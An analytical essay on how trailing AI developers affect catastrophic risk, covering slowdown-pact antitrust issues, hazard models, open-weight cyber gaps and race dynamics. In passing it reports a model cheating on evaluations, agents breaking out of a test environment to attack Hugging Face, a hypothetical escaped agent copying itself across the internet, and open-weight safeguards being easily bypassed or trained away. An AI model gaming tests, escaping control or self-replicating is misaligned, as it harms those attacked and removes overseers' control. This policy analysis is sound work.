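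A developer that stops on its own is in a much safer legal position because it has made no agreement with a rival. A developer that has fallen behind could therefore pause lawfully even where a knowledge-sharing pact would be illegal. OpenAI's Charter promise is more legally doubtful, since it depends on an agreement with the rival that OpenAI would assist. The terms that make a pact reliable, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence that the pact exists.

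On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. A trailing developer that wanted to prove to the leader that it had stopped would need to be careful how it did so.

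The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted regulators to explain which kinds of cooperation they would allow. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies can't apply for one there.

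Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Under such a law, companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another, and a trailing developer wouldn't have to trust the leader to pause in return.

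## How trailing developers change catastrophic risk

A law that made developers stop at danger thresholds would affect a trailing developer only when its own models reached them. By then the leader might have passed the same thresholds months earlier without a disaster, so it isn't obvious that a second or third developer at that level adds any danger. It could add danger by having an accident with its own models, by spreading dangerous capabilities to others, or by pushing the leader to hurry. It could also reduce the danger by stopping any one developer from becoming too powerful.

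### Accidents with the trailing developer's own models

A trailing developer adds to the risk of an accident if its models eventually become capable of catastrophic harm, if that capability is still dangerous once better models exist, and if the developer can make mistakes that the leader hasn't already taught everyone to avoid.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures catastrophic risk as a hazard, the rate at which disasters occur. Hazards add up over time and across developers, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that a disaster happens. Suppose the leader's models contribute 0.05, which gives a probability of 4.9%. Three followers that contribute 0.05 each would raise the probability to 18%. If they learned from the leader and contributed only 0.01 each, they would raise it to 7.7%.

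There is some evidence that trailing developers have safety problems. The security company Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Trailing developers also tend to get lower safety grades. But being ahead doesn't prevent accidents, since OpenAI was a leader when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

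A weaker model may also be fairly harmless when stronger ones already exist. If an AI agent from a trailing developer escaped and began copying itself across the internet, defenders could use the leader's models to find and stop it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build this view into their model of an AI race, in which the danger depends only on the most capable firm. Gan instead counts the danger from every developer's models.

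This objection is persuasive for loss of control, provided the leader's own AI is under control, but less so for harm that is hard to stop once it begins, such as an epidemic of an engineered virus.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that releases weights can contribute to a catastrophe without having an accident. The model only has to help with something dangerous that someone wants to do and the target isn't ready for.

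*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why a developer can't intervene after releasing a model's weights. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on controlling access. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can share copies and run them on private machines that the developer can't monitor.

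The main remaining safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. But this training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI found that people can often reverse this training easily.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64–100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which does not, also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

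Barry's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity is based on GLM-5.3's score of 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. No one was defending the networks, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap was roughly unchanged. On three new networks, Moonshot's model matched one that Anthropic had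 released in June.

The frontier moves fast enough that a lag of a few months is a substantial gap in capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study in which the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete doubled every 5.7 months. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so they could complete tasks about half as long.

### Whether six months is enough to fix the flaws

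While other developers trail the frontier, defenders can use a frontier model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get a model that finds the same ones. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

An attacker only has to find a software flaw and build a way to exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, as Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit*. By convention, a person who reports a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, with a possible 30-day extension.

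Suppose a restricted model appears on day 0, an open-weight model that can find the same flaws appears at the end of the gap, and users take 30 days to install a fix. The table shows the last day defenders can report a flaw and still protect users before the open-weight model appears.

| Gap | Fix takes 90 days | Fix takes 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (213 days) | day 93 | day 63 |
| 6 months (182 days) | day 62 | day 32 |
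| 4½ months (137 days) | day 17 | already too late on day 0 |

The shortest gap is probably the most realistic for GLM-5.3, because defenders lost their head start when Z.ai released the weights, not when Epoch measured the gap in October. The release was in August, only about four and a half months after closed models reached the same level.

The number of flaws is also a problem. Software makers would have to fix about 50 a day to get through 10,000 of them in six to seven months.

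Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each (Lee 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 30 days that users take to install a fix in this example may therefore be the most dangerous period.

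In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders do best when they get a new AI model before attackers do. Giving both sides the model at the same time doesn't help defenders and can leave them worse off, because attackers still have fewer steps to complete. The result depends partly on capability estimates from a panel of language models, but it suggests that a trailing developer can undo the benefit of a leader's careful release by giving everyone a similar model on the same day.

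### The disaster that hasn't happened

Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the warnings had not come true. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, and its weights had been public for over a month with little sign of serious harm. Lambert also argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without creating a new kind of crisis.

Reports of critical vulnerabilities then surged in what people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the original argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, for example, a hacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

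This record is good evidence that a release at GLM-5.3's level doesn't automatically cause a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about models at Mythos's level, because GLM-5.3 scored five points lower than Mythos on Epoch's index. The test of open weights at Mythos's level may have begun only in November, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Biological risks are different because a software update can't protect a population from a new virus.

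### What people gain from released weights

The same capabilities help defenders, because software makers can fix vulnerabilities once they know about them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old.

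A restricted program helps only the defenders that its owner admits. A hospital or a small software project can download an open-weight model without asking anyone and use it to search private code without sending that code to another company. Hugging Face turned to open models after commercial ones refused to help it analyze the attack on its systems.

Open models also tend to be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

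Attackers can use the same models at the same prices. A large company that already has early access to the leader's model gains little from an open release and faces better-equipped attackers. Organizations without early access gain more, so an open release helps defenders most when leaders have denied most of them that access.

Released weights also let outsiders do safety research they can't do through an app. They can study a model's internal calculations, test how retraining changes its behavior, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model. AISI says some of its research on model transparency requires this access. Such work could reduce catastrophic risk if it led to reliable ways of detecting a model that hides its intentions.

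A developer could share its weights only with selected researchers instead of releasing them openly, but it would then choose who scrutinizes its models. The main limitation of relying on open models for this scrutiny is that the newest closed model may have problems that older open ones don't. This is less serious when open models trail by three to six months than it would be if they trailed by several years.

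The third benefit is independence from a few suppliers. An organization that has a model's weights can keep using it if the developer raises prices, retires the model or goes out of business. The export order that cut foreign users off from Claude Fable 5 in June could not have disabled a model they had already downloaded. Having a variety of models in use also protects against shared failures. If most hospitals and power companies relied on two closed models, one faulty update could affect a large share of them at once.

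But many copies of one popular open model could share a fault too, and users would not receive a fix automatically. They would also still need someone to train the next model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models came from a handful of Chinese developers, so a country that used open models to avoid relying on Anthropic might instead rely on a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

### How long a leader could pause

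A trailing developer can put pressure on the leader without having an accident or releasing anything. A leader that wants to stay ahead has a reason to cut back on safety work if that work takes time and a rival could catch up in the meantime.

Lead time is how long a leader could pause before a rival drew level. It isn't the same as the gap, which is how long ago the leader passed the rival's current level. If a rival usually matches a model g days after its release, and the leader's best model has been out for a days, then

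lead time = g − a.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for 24 days. Moonshot had taken 64 days to match the previous version, Fable 5.1. If it took 64 days again, Anthropic's remaining lead over Moonshot was 40 days. According to Raschka, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and a delay that long would leave a lead of 71 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, which would leave 151 days.

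These figures may be too low. Anthropic might have a better model that it hasn't released, and a rival that learns from the leader's outputs would have less to copy during a pause.

OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic, much closer than Moonshot, so Anthropic's lead time was close to zero if it paused alone. Most of the pressure on a leader probably comes from a close competitor, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused together, Moonshot's progress would determine how long they could wait. Trailing developers therefore matter most when the leaders have agreed to slow down.

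Trailing developers can also influence governments. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared in June while the Trump administration was still deciding how to release Anthropic's strongest models. One reaction, summed up in the title of Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is that restricting the leader's model seems less worthwhile if a similar one will soon be free.

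### Adding firms to the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it had competed, so it may as well try to win.

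Below the critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources can make a disaster less likely, because it spends some of those resources on safety. This is an argument for a few well-funded developers instead of many poorly funded ones.

The results assume that being first is enormously valuable and that speed and safety compete for a fixed pool of resources. The second assumption is less realistic for trailing developers. Meta paid for its models with advertising profits, which wouldn't have gone to safety work at Anthropic if Meta hadn't built the models.

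### When progress is hidden

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would slow down without a law requiring them to. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a constant fraction, g, of full speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. At levels in between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

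Holding back is harder if a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival puts a model into use, after a delay of L. If firms that hold back to do safety research progress at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly returned to full speed could build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival noticed. With a six-month delay and g equal to one half, that lead would be three months of full-speed progress.

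The table applies the paper's formula to a simple case in which the disaster rate is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. It uses growth and discount rates from one of the paper's examples, with g = 0.5. Time is in periods, and one period is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Disaster rate per period | Longest delay at which both firms still hold back |
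|---|---|
| 0.4 | they race even with no delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.8 | 0.35 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1 or more | any delay |

The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a cheater also risks destroying its own business. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

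The model has two firms that start from the same position and care only about their own profits, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. A follower in this model can cause a disaster only by affecting what the leader does. The result is still relevant to real trailing developers, because a leader that can't see a rival's unreleased models can't tell whether it has months to spare or none.

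### What a common rule would change

Gan calculates how fast developers would go during a takeoff, the period in which AI advances from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for research. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but makes a disaster more likely for everyone.

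One more month of delay is worthwhile to a racing developer only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the month's delay must reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule slowed all developers equally, none could gain on another, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

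| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and 75% for three developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set κ so that three developers would choose that speed, so these figures are not predictions. The useful result is how the figures change when the number of developers or the rules change. Gan also assumes that safety spending is fixed and that the danger ends when the takeoff ends.

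The table covers only equally capable developers, but the prize formula also applies to unequal ones. Under the formula, a developer with a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, and each rival wins about 22% of the time. If the advantage of arriving first is that modest, even a developer a year behind has a reason to race, and the leader has a reason to worry about that rival.

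Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their research findings immediately, because none of them could then get ahead. Real open-weight releases come later and omit much of the research, so they would only partly reduce the pressure to race. The calculation also leaves out competition from abroad and misuse by the public, so openness could slow the race but also give attackers better tools.

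The two papers differ on how much one developer's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one developer credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow only part of the way, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers.

### Rivals as a check on power

A leader with no close rivals would be under less pressure to hurry, but it might become too powerful. A company or government with far better AI than anyone else could use it to dominate markets, break into computer systems or suppress opponents. Courts, voters and customers might be unable to stop it. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that the first state or coalition with such an AI would threaten everyone else's existence, either by coercing them or by losing control of the AI.

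A rival that is only slightly behind makes this less likely, because it can detect and resist some of what the leader tries to do and gives customers and governments an alternative. To do so, the rival has to be close enough to matter, independent of the leader and willing to oppose it. Several American companies could limit one another's commercial power, for example, but they might be a poor check on an American government that could give orders to all of them.

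Near rivals also make it harder to agree to slow down. Going from three developers to eight raises the number of pairs that have to trust each other from three to 28. In late September 2026, Nvidia and five American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord committing them to safety controls and audits. None of the Chinese developers signed. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan calculates that more safety work alone would achieve only part of what a common rule would. In that calculation, raising the share of computing power every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because developers would also race faster.

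Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that international cooperation can prevent a dangerous concentration of power as well as slow the race. If countries agree not to race and can check that others comply, none of them gets far enough ahead to dominate. That would be safer than relying on competition, but it requires more trust than six companies in one country have yet reached over how fast to develop AI.

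### When only the first system matters

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance between states or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. A developer several months behind the frontier is much more dangerous in the second case.

Suppose the leader's model becomes capable of some catastrophic harm in month 0 and a trailing developer matches it in month 6.5. If defenses against that harm are ready in month 4, the trailing developer's model comes too late to cause it, but if they aren't ready until month 12, the model is dangerous for five and a half months. Vaccines and protective equipment against an engineered disease could take years to prepare, so even a model well over a year behind could help cause a catastrophe.

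Only the first system matters if it settles the outcome before anyone else catches up. Its owner could use it to stop every rival, or it could escape control and cause a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that whoever comes second has no chance of controlling AGI. On that assumption, racing is rational even if the winner will probably fail to control it, since a small chance of control is better than none. Dung doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A developer that would still have some influence in second place has less reason to accept a high risk of disaster to come first.

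The speed of progress affects which case applies. In Gan's takeoff scenario, AI research accelerates as the models improve, so the same gap in months becomes a larger gap in capability. A developer three months behind at the start would trail by about 4% of the distance between the scenario's two milestones. If it stayed three months behind, it would be only halfway between them when the leader reached the second.
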